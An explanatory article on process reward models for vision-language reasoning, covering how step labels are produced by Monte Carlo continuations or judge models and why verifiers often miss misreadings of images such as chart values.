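# Process reward models for vision-language reasoning and the visual errors they miss

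## Step verifiers and the two ways a step about an image can fail

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Given a bar chart and a question about it, most current models write a solution in steps before they state an answer. A process reward model, also called a step verifier or just a verifier, is a second model that scores those steps one at a time. Researchers use the scores to choose among several solutions, to steer a search while a solution is being written, or to train the model that writes the solutions, which is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

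*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of outcome and process reward models, defines both in terms of a problem p and the steps of a solution, τ₁, …, τₙ. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ). A process reward model gives each step its own score, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ), which depends on the problem and on every step up to and including that one. When the problem comes with a picture, p contains both the picture and the question. Scoring each step shows where a solution goes wrong, but somebody has to decide what counts as a step and find a label for each one before training can start.

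The simplest use of these scores is to choose among the different solutions a policy writes when run several times with some randomness. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Majority vote, or self-consistency, needs no verifier and takes the most common final answer. Pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of the N solutions is right. It is the ceiling for best-of-N, since no verifier can pick a right solution that the policy never wrote. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a question whose answer is 25%, and five of them end in 50% and three in 25%. Majority vote gets the question wrong, pass@8 counts it as solved, and best-of-8 gets it right only if the verifier scores one of those three highest.

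Early work on step verification used text-only mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier on solutions whose steps human annotators had labelled. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so other groups soon found ways to label steps automatically. In 2025, researchers extended step verification to problems with images, and VisualPRM was among the first verifiers of this kind.

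### One chart, two wrong solutions

A chart has two bars, 40 for last year and 50 for this year, and a question asks by what percentage the quantity grew. The right answer is (50 − 40) / 40 = 25%. The two solutions below get it wrong.

| Step | Solution that misreads the chart | Solution that divides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last year's bar stands at 40. | Last year's bar stands at 40. |
| 2 | This year's bar stands at 60. | This year's bar stands at 50. |
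| 3 | The difference is 60 − 40 = 20. | The difference is 50 − 40 = 10. |
| 4 | Growth is 20 / 40 = 50%. | Growth is 10 / 50 = 20%. |

An answer key can only mark both solutions wrong. *ThinkWise* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training, where a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show whether the logic failed or the model misperceived the image. A step verifier should also show where each solution fails, by rejecting step 2 on the left and step 4 on the right.

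Step 2 on the left is a perception error, a step that misstates what the image shows. Inventing a third bar would also be a perception error. Step 4 on the right is a reasoning error, a step that draws a wrong conclusion from its premises. Both values are correct, but the solution calculates growth by dividing by this year's figure instead of last year's.

Steps 3 and 4 on the left make no mistake of their own, but they rest on a false visual premise, which is a false claim about the image that later steps depend on. If the bars did stand at 40 and 60, the growth would be 50%, so the argument is valid but unsound in the logical sense.

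A reader who has only the text and not the chart can still catch the wrong division, because that error lies in how one line follows from another. This reader cannot catch the misreading of the chart, because the same four lines would be a correct solution for a chart whose bars stand at 40 and 60. A verifier whose scores did not depend on the image would therefore have to give those lines the same scores for either chart, and the better it was at checking arithmetic, the higher those scores would be.

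A misreading does not always make the final answer wrong. If the question were only whether the quantity grew, a reading of 60 would lead to the same answer as a reading of 50. The solution would then match the answer key despite its perception error.

Real solutions don't always divide this cleanly, and researchers draw the line between perception and reasoning in different places. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning chains with exactly one error each, counts misidentified objects, misinterpreted spatial relations and misread symbols as errors of visual perception, and has separate categories for misapplied knowledge and misunderstood questions. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) put the boundary between identification and derivation. They define perception as identifying which entities a diagram contains, how they relate to one another and which principles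 it depicts, and reasoning as what a model then does with that information. Their definition of perception is broad enough to include a wrong scientific account of a depicted system, which *MMErroR* would presumably count as misapplied knowledge. Under the narrower definitions above, a model that sees the block on the slope correctly and then applies the wrong law of friction has made a reasoning error.

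### How often policies misread the image

If policies seldom misread images, a verifier that checked only the text would miss few errors. Several groups have examined wrong answers to find out what went wrong.

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that in their setup rewards correct final answers. They then drew 200 of the model's failures from four benchmarks of geometry, school mathematics and science, and visual logic. They sorted these by hand into errors of perception, reasoning and calculation, plus cases where the final answer contradicted the steps, and classified 67% as perception errors. In many of the failures, the algebra was correct but the model had misread the image, for instance by attaching a label to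 the wrong side of a figure.

The 67% comes from 200 cases from one small model after one kind of training, which is too narrow a sample to support the abstract's claim about current multimodal reasoning in general. With 200 cases, the margin of sampling error is six or seven points either way. The share also changes with the training. When the same group added a term to the training objective that favours responses that depend on the image, perception errors fell by 30.5%.

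Larger and newer models still make many visual errors. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos built around charts, includes a hand inspection of 120 wrong responses from Gemini-3.1-Pro. Perceptual errors made up 47.5%, reasoning errors 42.5% and misread instructions the rest. In every perceptual case, the relevant frames were in the model's input. Most of the reasoning errors were misjudgments about whether the evidence supported a claim, and only one response (0.8%) was a pure arithmetic error. Misreading a bar, as in one of the table's two solutions, is therefore still a common kind of error for a strong model, while the wrong division in the other is rare.

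The imbalance looks greater for figures from the life sciences. In *VIALS* (2026), between 83% and 93% of each model's errors came from reading or interpreting the figure, and 3.8% to 10.7% were errors in quantitative reasoning. But the larger group is defined broadly, and includes misunderstandings of how a plot, a tree or a plasmid map works as well as miscounted cells and values read from the wrong lane.

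The largest count comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), who classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on questions about everyday photographs and video clips in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. They attribute 53% of the failures to perception, 5% to reasoning and 41% to what they call latent inference, meaning conclusions about things a scene implies but doesn't show. They excluded every question that needed calculation or specialist knowledge, so the 5% is not evidence about mathematics. They also count failures where the model missed a decisive visual cue, 21% of the total, as latent inference. These could reasonably be counted as perception failures instead, which would raise perception's share to 74%.

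However, *SciVQR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems with figures, found that reasoning failures were the main source of error for all four models in an analysis of 100 sampled wrong predictions. Models that write long chains of reasoning, such as o4-mini, mostly got their visual premises right and then made errors in inference. Models without such chains, such as GPT-4o, had more trouble with the premises. Perceptual errors may persist even as policies learn to reason at length. Nearly half of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures on chart videos were perceptual, although it is a later model than any that *SciVQR* names in this comparison. The share of perceptual errors seems to depend at least as much on the kind of problem as on the kind of model.

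These shares all depend on how someone chose to categorize the errors. Jaiswal and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which they gave five models physics and geometry problems in several forms, including one with the original diagram and one with a human-written caption in its place. If a model fails with the diagram but succeeds with the caption, the diagram presumably caused the failure. With the caption, the models solved between 33% and 58% of the geometry problems they had failed with the diagram. In physics, the share ranged from 7% for LLaMA-4 Maverick to 61% for Gemini-2.5 Flash.

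The recovery rates probably overstate how often misreading the figure causes a failure. A model that gets a second try at a failed problem will sometimes solve it by chance. Replacing the diagram with a caption also causes new failures. Gemini-2.5 Flash recovered 54% of its geometry failures, yet its overall accuracy in geometry rose only from 65.0% to 67.0%, so it must have lost many problems that it had solved from the diagram. The reference captions also cover the scientific principles at work, which gives the model part of the reasoning. The contrast between easy and hard problems holds despite these doubts. The human caption raised average accuracy from 46.9% to 73.2% on Geometry3K, a set of school exercises, but only from 32.1% to 32.4% on the Olympiad problems, which suggests that seeing the figure correctly is no longer what limits the models when the mathematics is hard enough.

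A misread value in a solution does not prove that the policy cannot read that value from the image. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about the sum, difference or order of two values in a chart. Each model had to extract the two values from the chart, solve the question from the true values without the chart, and answer the original question directly. Across four models, between 40.2% and 75.6% of the wrong direct answers came on questions where the same model had passed both of the other tests. The models gave only final answers, so there are no written steps to check for the fault. Still, the result suggests that a model that writes a false "60" for a bar in its solution might well say 50 if asked for that value alone.

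Results in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a policy that misreads an image in step 2 is unlikely to correct the error later. The study divided written solutions into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark every passage in which the model reconsidered something. Models reconsidered their reasoning more often up to the middle of a solution and less often after that, but remarks about rechecking the image, such as "let me double-check the picture", declined from the start. The study counts remarks, not corrections, and its models date from 2025 or before.

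Majority vote may not help much either. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, so that the right one gets the most votes. Guo and colleagues found that on questions where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. They compared different models, not repeated samples from one, but samples from a single model are, if anything, likely to be more alike. If five of eight solutions read the second bar as 60, the majority answer will be 50%.

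The verifier receives both the chart and the solution, so it has the information it needs to reject the 60. It could score each step by comparing claims about the image with the image itself, or by checking that the step follows from the earlier ones. Both methods give the same verdict on the solution that divides wrongly, but they give different verdicts when the text is coherent and the image contradicts it. Which method are existing step verifiers closer to, and what would it take to make them check the image?

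## How training labels for steps are made

A verifier learns from labelled steps, so whether it checks the image depends a good deal on how those steps were labelled. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had 13 people label the 26,950 steps of a test set, which took three days. At that pace, the same people would have needed more than 220 days to label the training set, which has about 2 million steps. The group instead labelled it automatically by counting how often solutions continued from a step end in the right answer, which does not test whether the step itself is true.

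### Counting right answers

The training set, VisualPRM400K, starts from an existing collection of questions about charts, documents, science diagrams, mathematics and everyday photographs. InternVL2.5 models, a family of open vision-language models, wrote four solutions to each question. The pipeline splits every solution into steps, and merges them evenly when there are more than 12. It then takes the solution up to and including step i and has a model finish it 16 times. The expected accuracy of step i is

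mcᵢ = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (continuations sampled).

The label derived from this fraction is called a Monte Carlo label because it relies on random sampling. In VisualPRM400K, a step counts as correct if mcᵢ > 0, so one successful continuation out of 16 is enough.

The resulting dataset has about 400,000 solutions, which average 5.6 steps of about 23 words each. Roughly 10% of the steps are labelled "incorrect". Labelling 2 million steps this way takes some 32 million continuations, but it needs no annotators, only questions with known answers. *VisualPRM400K* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same paper, is named after the dataset.

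### How a misreading gets a correct label

Take step 2 of the misread chart solution, which puts this year's bar at 60 instead of 50. Suppose each of the 16 continuations from there has a probability p of reaching the right answer, 25%, in spite of the misreading. All 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, so the false step gets the label "correct" with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

For p = 0.25, this is 99%. For p = 0.05, it is still 56%.

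Guessing is the simplest way to get such a p. A continuation that picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, and half the time on a yes/no question. VisualPRM400K includes multiple-choice science questions from sets such as AI2D and ScienceQA.

A continuation can also go back to the chart and read the bar as 50. This is probably rare, because Jin and colleagues found that remarks about rechecking the image become less frequent as a solution goes on. But one such continuation in 16 is enough for the false step to pass. If the question is only whether the quantity grew, p may be close to 1, which makes the false step almost certain to pass.

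Monte Carlo labeling can still catch a misreading when the right answer is hard to reach by accident and the model relies on its earlier steps without rechecking the image. When the chart question asks for a percentage and offers no options, a continuation that uses the 60 will almost always end in 50%. If the model never rechecks the chart, all 16 continuations fail and step 2 is correctly labeled as wrong.

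A false step can get a better label when a stronger model completes the solution, because that model is more likely to correct the error. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from text-only mathematics, a question about two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution so far has wrongly factored 133 as 13 × 10. A weak model continues from there and gets the wrong answer. A strong model notices that these factors don't lead to whole numbers, finds 19 × 7 instead, and reaches the right answer, 205. A model that reads images more accurately could presumably recover from a misread bar in the same way.

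### Valid steps on hard questions

A step can have a low p because the question is hard, even if the step itself is fine. If the model solves a question only one time in twenty, a harmless opening step also has p = 0.05, and the rule labels it incorrect with probability 44%. A misreading from which the model recovers one time in twenty has the same p, so the two steps cannot be distinguished by their 16 outcomes.

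One published sample from VisualPRM400K comes close to this. The image shows a letter, and the question asks what date it mentions. The first step of the solution only announces that some steps will follow and makes no claim about the letter, yet just one of its 16 continuations reached an answer that counted as right. If that one had also failed, the dataset would have labeled the step as an error.

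A verifier trained on such labels may learn to give low scores to opening steps in general. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, manually inspected a sample of cases in which VisualPRM had misjudged a step. They attributed 19 of the 57 errors they classified to what they call first-step bias, in which VisualPRM gives a low score to a step that only restates or paraphrases the question. They think the labels are probably the cause, since hard questions lower the expected accuracy of even the first steps, but they did not test this by retraining the verifier on other labels.

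One possible remedy for lucky misreadings is to require more than one success. The table gives the probability that a step gets the label "correct" under the published rule and two stricter ones.

| Chance p that a continuation succeeds | At least 1 of 16 | At least 2 of 16 | At least 5 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 0.50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

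The stricter rules label misreadings more accurately and valid steps on hard questions less accurately, by the same amount. If five successes were required, nearly every opening step of a question that the model solves one time in twenty would be labeled an error. The rule in the second column also does little about guessing, since a misreading on a four-option question still passes 94% of the time.

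Wang and colleagues trained versions of VisualPRM under several such rules and found that the generous one worked best. They measured the accuracy of the solutions the verifier picked out of eight, averaged over seven benchmarks, and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps) on steps that people had labelled. Requiring two successes lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 40.4% and macro-F1 from 62.0 to 61.0. Requiring five lowered them to 40.0% and 60.2. These differences are small, but macro-F1 falls each time the rule gets stricter, probably because the stricter rules mislabel more valid steps than they catch false ones. However, both measures combine all kinds of errors, so they wouldn't show whether a stricter rule had made the verifier better at rejecting misreadings and worse at everything else.

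The group also tried labelling each step by the change in expected accuracy from the previous step, mcᵢ − mcᵢ₋₁, so that a step is good if it raises the accuracy and bad if it lowers it. In theory, this seems like the right rule for misreadings. If the chart solution goes from 15 successes after step 1 to 4 after step 2, both steps count as correct under the published rule, but step 2 counts as bad under this one. An opening step would also no longer be marked down because the question is hard.

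Sixteen continuations are too few to measure a change well. If two successive steps each lead to the right answer half the time, their counts will match in only 14% of cases, so noise will usually make equally good steps look different. The verifier trained on changes did much worse, with a macro-F1 of 55.0 against 62.0, which Wang and colleagues also attribute to noise in the labels. More continuations would reduce the noise, but halving the error takes four times as many, and the dataset already needed tens of millions.

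### What happens to the steps after the misreading

The last step of the misread chart solution, 20 / 40 = 50%, is a valid calculation, but so little of the solution remains that almost every continuation ends in the wrong answer, and the step is labeled "incorrect". Step 2, which contains the misreading, is more likely to avoid that label because a continuation from there has more steps in which to correct the error. The dataset can therefore label the misreading as correct and the valid division as incorrect. A verifier trained on many such solutions would learn to identify the wrong step as the error.

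Some earlier work on text trained verifiers only on the steps up to the first one labelled incorrect. Wang and colleagues used the labels of all steps, because stopping early made the results slightly worse (a macro-F1 of 61.6 instead of 62.0). Using all the labels is reasonable if the aim is to pick the solution with the right answer, because a solution built on a misread bar is still headed for the wrong answer at step 4, and a low score there helps to reject it. But a step can then be labelled incorrect without containing a mistake of its own, which is what a person judging the step would look for.

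Kuang and colleagues also describe a final-step bias. In 6 of their 57 steps, VisualPRM gave high scores to every earlier step of a correct solution but a low score to the last, which was sound and stated the right answer. They tentatively attribute this to the way Monte Carlo labels depend on the outcome. It isn't obvious how that would cause the bias, because a last step that states the right answer should succeed in all 16 continuations and get the label "correct". The verifier may have learned to associate the last position with errors. In solutions that fail, the last step almost always gets the label "incorrect", while earlier steps often avoid it because a continuation happens to reach the right answer, so last steps are labeled "incorrect" more often overall.

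Another possible explanation is that the pipeline sometimes fails to recognize a right answer. In the sample with the letter, the letter contains the date 11/20. Nine of the 16 continuations from the second-to-last step counted as right. The last step gives 11/20 as the answer, but its expected accuracy is 0, presumably because the answer key has the date in another form. If so, the dataset trains the verifier to treat a correct reading of the letter as an error. Six cases are too few to decide between these explanations, and both could be true.

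### Labels from a model that judges each step

The alternative to counting outcomes is to have a strong model label each step as correct or incorrect, given the image. Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, built the VL-PRM300K dataset this way. GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions to each question in a format that first lists what the image shows and then reasons from it, so every step belongs to either perception or reasoning. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, then used the image, the question and the earlier steps to label each step correct or incorrect, with a short explanation.

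The judge does not need the right answer to the question, so it can reject a false step even when the solution reaches the right answer by luck. In the misread chart example, if o4-mini itself read the bar as 50, it would reject step 2. The pipeline discards everything after the first error, so the valid arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 would get no label, rather than being wrongly penalized as it is by the Monte Carlo labels.

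VL-PRM300K has 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million steps. The judge labelled 17% of the steps incorrect, and 86% of these errors are perceptual. The 86% figure fits with other evidence that models often misread images, but the labelling procedure raises it, because perception steps come first in every solution and the labels stop at the first error. If GPT-4.1 misreads a chart and then divides wrongly, only the misreading is counted.

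The mix of questions is also lopsided. About 199,000 of the 290,000 solutions are answers to RAVEN puzzles, which show a three-by-three grid of abstract shapes with one tile missing and ask the solver to choose the right tile from eight. The judge found an error in more than 99% of the puzzle solutions, so these account for 88% of all the errors in the dataset. Of the remaining labelled errors, 83% are still perceptual, but there are far fewer of them. For example, some 4,200 of the 16,000 solutions to questions from DVQA, a set about charts, contain an error, and about 3,000 of those errors are perceptual. A verifier trained on this dataset therefore gets more than fifty times as many examples of misread puzzles as of misread charts.

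The dataset may not need all its puzzles. Ong and colleagues made a second version with about 40,000 puzzle solutions instead of 199,000, and verifiers trained on it selected solutions about as well, with average accuracies within one point. They didn't test whether a version with more charts and documents would do better.

### Which labels are better?

Ong and colleagues also sampled 16 continuations from every step to compare the two kinds of labels on the same solutions. They trained verifiers on Monte Carlo labels with thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, where a step counts as correct if its expected accuracy exceeds the threshold. Verifiers trained on o4-mini's labels performed better overall than those trained on any of these. This is the best evidence that a judge's labels improve on Monte Carlo labels, but it shows how well the verifiers select solutions and only indirectly whether the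 labels are true.

On samples with an incorrect step, the two kinds of labels agree only about 20% of the time. Much of this disagreement could come from guessing at puzzles if the 20% was measured at a threshold of 0. A blind guess at a RAVEN puzzle is right one time in eight, so the chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶ = 88%. At that threshold, the Monte Carlo rule would therefore call 88% of the false steps correct even if every continuation were a pure guess, and the two kinds of labels would agree on the other 12%. In that case, the 20% figure would be weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels miss errors on questions with open answers, where they ought to do better.

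The disagreement also doesn't show which label is right, since o4-mini is a vision-language model and can misread images too. When it overlooks a misreading, the dataset labels the faulty step as correct. If it tends to miss errors in the same kind of detail, such as the exact height of a bar between two gridlines, the verifier will learn to accept those errors. o4-mini can also misread the image itself and reject an accurate step.

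Ong and colleagues guard against o4-mini missing an error, but not against it reporting an error that isn't there. They dropped about 13,000 solutions in which o4-mini found no error but the Monte Carlo labels did. They kept all 224,000 in which o4-mini found an error, whether or not the Monte Carlo labels agreed. This is understandable, because the two labels agree so rarely that requiring agreement would have removed most of the errors from the dataset. But it means that the labelled errors, which teach the verifier what to reject, depend entirely on o4-mini reading the images correctly. The puzzles are the biggest worry, because o4-mini rejected nearly every puzzle solution. A judge could do that without looking at the images, so the high error rate is not evidence that o4-mini saw the shapes correctly.

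### Filtering and reweighting

Since both kinds of labels contain errors, several groups combine them or try to limit the effect of the errors. Kuang and colleagues took about 20,100 solutions from VisualPRM400K that already had Monte Carlo labels and had Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger open model, judge the steps again. They removed solutions with formatting faults and those where the judge disagreed with the Monte Carlo labels, which left 13,000. The judge found errors in many solutions that had passed the Monte Carlo test at every step. Solutions with a misreading and a lucky continuation would be among them, if the judge read the image correctly. The filter cannot correct a wrong label, so it drops the whole solution, and the dropped solutions are likely to include many of the subtle errors that are most useful for training a verifier.

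In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues filter the labels without a judge. They compute Monte Carlo labels twice, once with a weak model writing the continuations and once with a strong one, and keep only the steps on which the two labels agree. They expect the two models to make opposite mistakes, because the strong model can reach the right answer after a false step, as in the example with 133, and the weak model can miss it after a valid one. They tested the filter on human-labelled solutions to 50 text-only mathematics questions. The weak model's labels were right for 78.2% of the steps and the strong model's for 83.4%. Where the two agreed, 94.1% of the labels were right.

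These three figures are consistent only if the models disagree on about 30% of the steps, assuming that every step is either right or wrong. Keeping only the labels they agree on therefore improves accuracy but discards nearly a third of the labels. Two strong models make a much poorer filter because they tend to recover from the same false steps. Their shared labels were right for just 85.6% of the steps, and by the same calculation they disagreed on only about 4%.

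However, a weak and a strong model can both reach the right answer by luck. On a four-option question, either model would label a misread step "correct" nearly every time, and their agreement would make the false label look reliable. Wang and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, because they rewrote all multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to discourage guessing. This lowers p where it is highest, and any pipeline that counts right answers could easily adopt it. It doesn't help with misreadings that have no effect on the answer. The 94.1% figure also comes from text, and the filter might do better or worse on claims about images.

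Wang and colleagues trained one verifier on 5,000 filtered solutions and another on 300,000 unfiltered ones. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, the solutions picked by the first verifier were right 75.2% of the time, and those picked by the second 75.5%. Making the smaller dataset took about one forty-fifth of the computing time. The filter explains only part of this result, because most of the gain came from the first few thousand labels, filtered or not. In a simpler version of the experiment, the policy scored 68.1% without a verifier, 73.1% with one trained on 5,000 unfiltered solutions, and 74.1% with one trained on 5,000 filtered solutions.

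In *MM-PRM*, Du, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained their verifier to predict a step's expected accuracy as a fraction instead of converting it to "correct" or "incorrect". A misread step that leads to the right answer one time in twenty then has a target of around 0.05, whereas the rule for VisualPRM400K would probably have marked it correct. This corrects the labels of most lucky misreadings on questions with open answers. But a valid first step on a hard question also has a target of 0.05 every time, whereas the VisualPRM400K rule would have marked it correct more often than not, so the change would probably make first-step bias worse.

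In *DreamPRM*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave the labels unchanged and give each source dataset a weight in training. They train the verifier on the weighted data, test it on a separate set of questions, and adjust the weights to improve the test result, so that datasets with unhelpful labels count for less. This could reduce the influence of a multiple-choice dataset with many lucky guesses, without anyone having to identify the guesses. But all the steps in a dataset share one weight, so a step that misreads a bar in a chart but is labeled correct counts as much as the accurate readings next to it.

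## How a verifier turns a solution into a score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution. A step verifier scores each step, and a simple rule combines the scores. In VisualPRM, for example, Wang and colleagues present each solution to the model as a chat. The first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and every later turn adds one more step. After each turn, the model replies "+" for a correct step or "−" for an incorrect one, and the probability it gives to "+" is the step's score.

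VisualPRM scores a whole solution in a single pass, which makes scoring fast. It reads the full chat with a "+" already in place of every reply and computes the probability of each "+", instead of writing the replies itself. But when it scores step 3 of the misread chart solution, the chat shows a "+" after step 2, even if the model gave that "+" a low probability. This could make the model more lenient toward steps that build on an error.

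Classifying a step as correct or incorrect from its score requires a cut-off. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested VisualPRM against their own verifier in *VRPRM*. They give VisualPRM's official cut-off as 0.85, so a step that scores 0.8 counts as incorrect. The cut-off is probably so high because about 90% of the training steps are labelled "correct", which pushes most scores up.

### Value and advantage

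The probability's meaning depends on the training labels. VisualPRM's labels record whether any continuation from a step succeeded, so its score estimates whether the solution can still succeed from that point. This is called value-based scoring, after the value function in reinforcement learning, which gives the expected reward from a given state. Advantage-based scoring uses labels based on the change in expected accuracy, so the score estimates whether the step itself made success more likely. In this case, the model chooses "+", "=" or "−" for a step that raises expected accuracy, leaves it about the same or lowers it, and the score is the probability of "+" minus the probability of "−".

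The two rules can disagree a good deal. The table applies both to the published sample with the letter, where the question asks for the date.

| Step | Successes out of 16 | Value label | Advantage label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announces that some steps will follow | 1 | + | no earlier step |
| 2. Plans to look for a date | 3 | + | + |
| 3. Consists of the heading "Steps broken down:" | 2 | + | − |
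| 4. Finds the date 11/20 in the letter | 9 | + | + |
| 5. Gives 11/20 as the final answer | 0 | − | − |

The advantage rule penalizes a heading because the count fell from 3 to 2, which is almost certainly noise. But it also identifies step 4 as the one that mattered, because the count jumps from 2 to 9 there, whereas the value rule gives step 4 the same label as the heading. In practice, the noise seems to outweigh this benefit. With InternVL2.5-8B as the policy, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 32.8% for a single solution, 37.4% when an advantage-based verifier picks one of eight, and 41.1% when a value-based one does. The advantage-based verifier therefore achieves only a little over half of the value-based verifier's gain.

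Neither label measures whether a step describes the image accurately. If a step in the chart solution calls the green bars blue, it gets a "+" for value and, noise aside, an "=" for advantage, the same labels it would get for naming the right colour. Misreading a bar's height may lower the counts, but a bad inference that lowers them by the same amount gets the same labels.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish value labels from correctness labels, which mark whether a step is right in itself. They note that a correct step doesn't necessarily make the right answer more likely. o4-mini's labels for VL-PRM300K are correctness labels, so they also cover a step's claims about the image. The survey also describes two text-only verifiers, BiRM and DuaShepherd, with separate outputs for a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer.

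Even a verifier that estimates correctness usually gives a single number per step. A score of 0.3 could mean that the step misreads the chart or that it divides by the wrong figure. *Grounding the Score* (2026) argues that standard verifiers mix up these two kinds of error because they score steps as if the visual premises were reliable.

### Verifiers that write an analysis first

A generative verifier writes an analysis before it gives a verdict, so in principle it can say what is wrong with a step. According to Liu and colleagues, generative verifiers typically outperform scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, particularly when choosing among solutions, but are usually slower. *GenPRM* describes a verifier for text-only mathematics that backs its analysis with code. Code can confirm that 20 / 40 is 50%, but it can't check a bar's height without first getting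 the right value from the chart.

VRPRM, the verifier of Chen and colleagues, receives the image, the question and all the steps, and writes one analysis of the whole solution in up to 1,024 tokens. It then outputs one token for each step in order, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, given the analysis and its own earlier verdicts. The probability of "1" is the step's score. Unlike VisualPRM, VRPRM keeps a rejected step marked as rejected when it scores the next one.

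Training has two stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, judge solutions from VisualPRM400K with access to the correct answers. They kept its reasoning only if its verdicts matched the Monte Carlo labels, then had it condense that reasoning into a short analysis for the verifier to imitate. The verdicts matched for 83% of the solutions without incorrect steps but only 47% of those with at least one, so the errors in the training set are likely to be the more obvious ones. The set is small, with 1,378 solutions and about 5,600 labelled steps.

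The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 40,000 solutions that have labels but no analyses. The model writes 16 evaluations of each solution, and those with better verdicts get a higher reward. Verdicts make up 92% of the reward, and the rest depends on the format and length of the output. The reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true, so an evaluation that misreads the bar as 60 can still earn the full reward if its verdicts match the labels.

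The labels are stricter than VisualPRM's. A step is labeled incorrect if at most 12.5% of its continuations succeed and correct if at least 75% do, and steps in between are excluded from the training signal. With 16 continuations per step, if each continuation from a misreading on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, the misreading would almost never be labeled correct. It would be labeled incorrect 20% of the time and otherwise excluded. But a valid opening step on a question that the model solves one time in twenty would be labeled incorrect 96% of the time, compared with 44% under VisualPRM's rule. The agreement with Kimi can filter out such cases in the first stage, but the second stage has no such check.

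The prompts in both training stages also include the right answer, which the verifier doesn't get at test time. If the prompt gives 25% and the solution ends in 50%, the model can tell that the solution is wrong without using the chart. It may therefore partly learn to explain why a solution is wrong when the answer already shows that it is, which is easier than finding an error without the answer.

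On human-labelled steps, VRPRM reaches a macro-F1 of 69.2 with the written analysis and 65.5 without it. Scoring a solution takes 2.1 seconds with the analysis and 0.55 without, while VisualPRM takes 0.4 seconds and reaches 62.2. The two VRPRM versions also differ in how they return scores, since without the analysis the model gives them all in one list instead of one at a time. The untrained base model also writes an analysis but gets only 42.5, below the 50 that random guessing would score, so the analysis is of little use without the training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the analysis helps the model work out how the steps depend on one another. That would help it check the logic but wouldn't necessarily help it catch misreadings.

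For each step of a solution, GM-PRM (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) writes the step's purpose, whether it matches the image, and whether its logic holds, then gives a final verdict. On the misread chart solution, it should mark step 2 as logically sound but inconsistent with the image. It stops at the first incorrect step and writes a corrected version.

The training data consists of about 20,000 solutions to geometry and function questions from VisualPRM400K, with analyses by GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues kept those where GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the Monte Carlo labels. Like the similar filter that Kuang and colleagues used, this discards misreadings that GPT-4o rejected but the Monte Carlo labels accepted because a continuation happened to reach the right answer. The training also leaves the image encoder unchanged, as does VRPRM's, so it can improve how the verifier uses the encoder's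 output but not how much of the image that output captures.

The corrected step lets the verifier add to the pool of solutions as well as choose from it. To produce eight solutions, the policy first writes four. When GM-PRM finds an error in one of them, the policy continues from the accepted steps and the corrected one. When it finds no error, the policy writes another solution from scratch. In the chart example, GM-PRM would replace "60" with "50" and the policy would finish the calculation. But if GM-PRM misreads the bar, it puts a false premise into a solution that may have been right.

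The correction seems to add little. Across three policies and five benchmarks, it raised pass@8 by 0.9 to 1.3 points, for example from 62.5% to 63.4% for MiniCPM-V-2.6. The full method raised accuracy by 2.9 to 5.9 points over the policies' average, so most of this gain probably comes from choosing well among the solutions. Corrections could still make that choice easier by adding correct solutions to questions that already had one, which pass@8 doesn't measure.

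### Can the analysis repeat the misreading?

A generative verifier has the solution in its input while it writes its analysis. If this year's bar is at 50 but step 2 reads it as 60, the analysis may say that the step correctly reads the bar as 60, and the verdict will follow from that. This problem, known as response anchoring, can occur even when the verifier reads the bar as 50 if asked directly. A longer analysis doesn't help if its description of the image comes from the solution. GM-PRM has to say whether a step matches the image, but it can write that the step matches without having checked.

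VRPRM may be more exposed to this problem. In its inference settings, the model receives the image only when it writes the analysis, although the score formula still lists the image as an input. If the verdicts do come from text alone, the model can't later correct a detail that the analysis omits or gets wrong.

This could happen, but in at least one case it doesn't. In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, a solution to a visual puzzle miscounts the shaded petals at step 3. VRPRM's score drops to nearly zero there and stays low for the conclusions that depend on the count. One example chosen by the developers can't show how often this works, but it shows that an analysis can contradict the solution about the image. A person can also read a written analysis to see which value the verifier took from the chart, which a score of 0.95 alone doesn't show.

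### From step scores to one score

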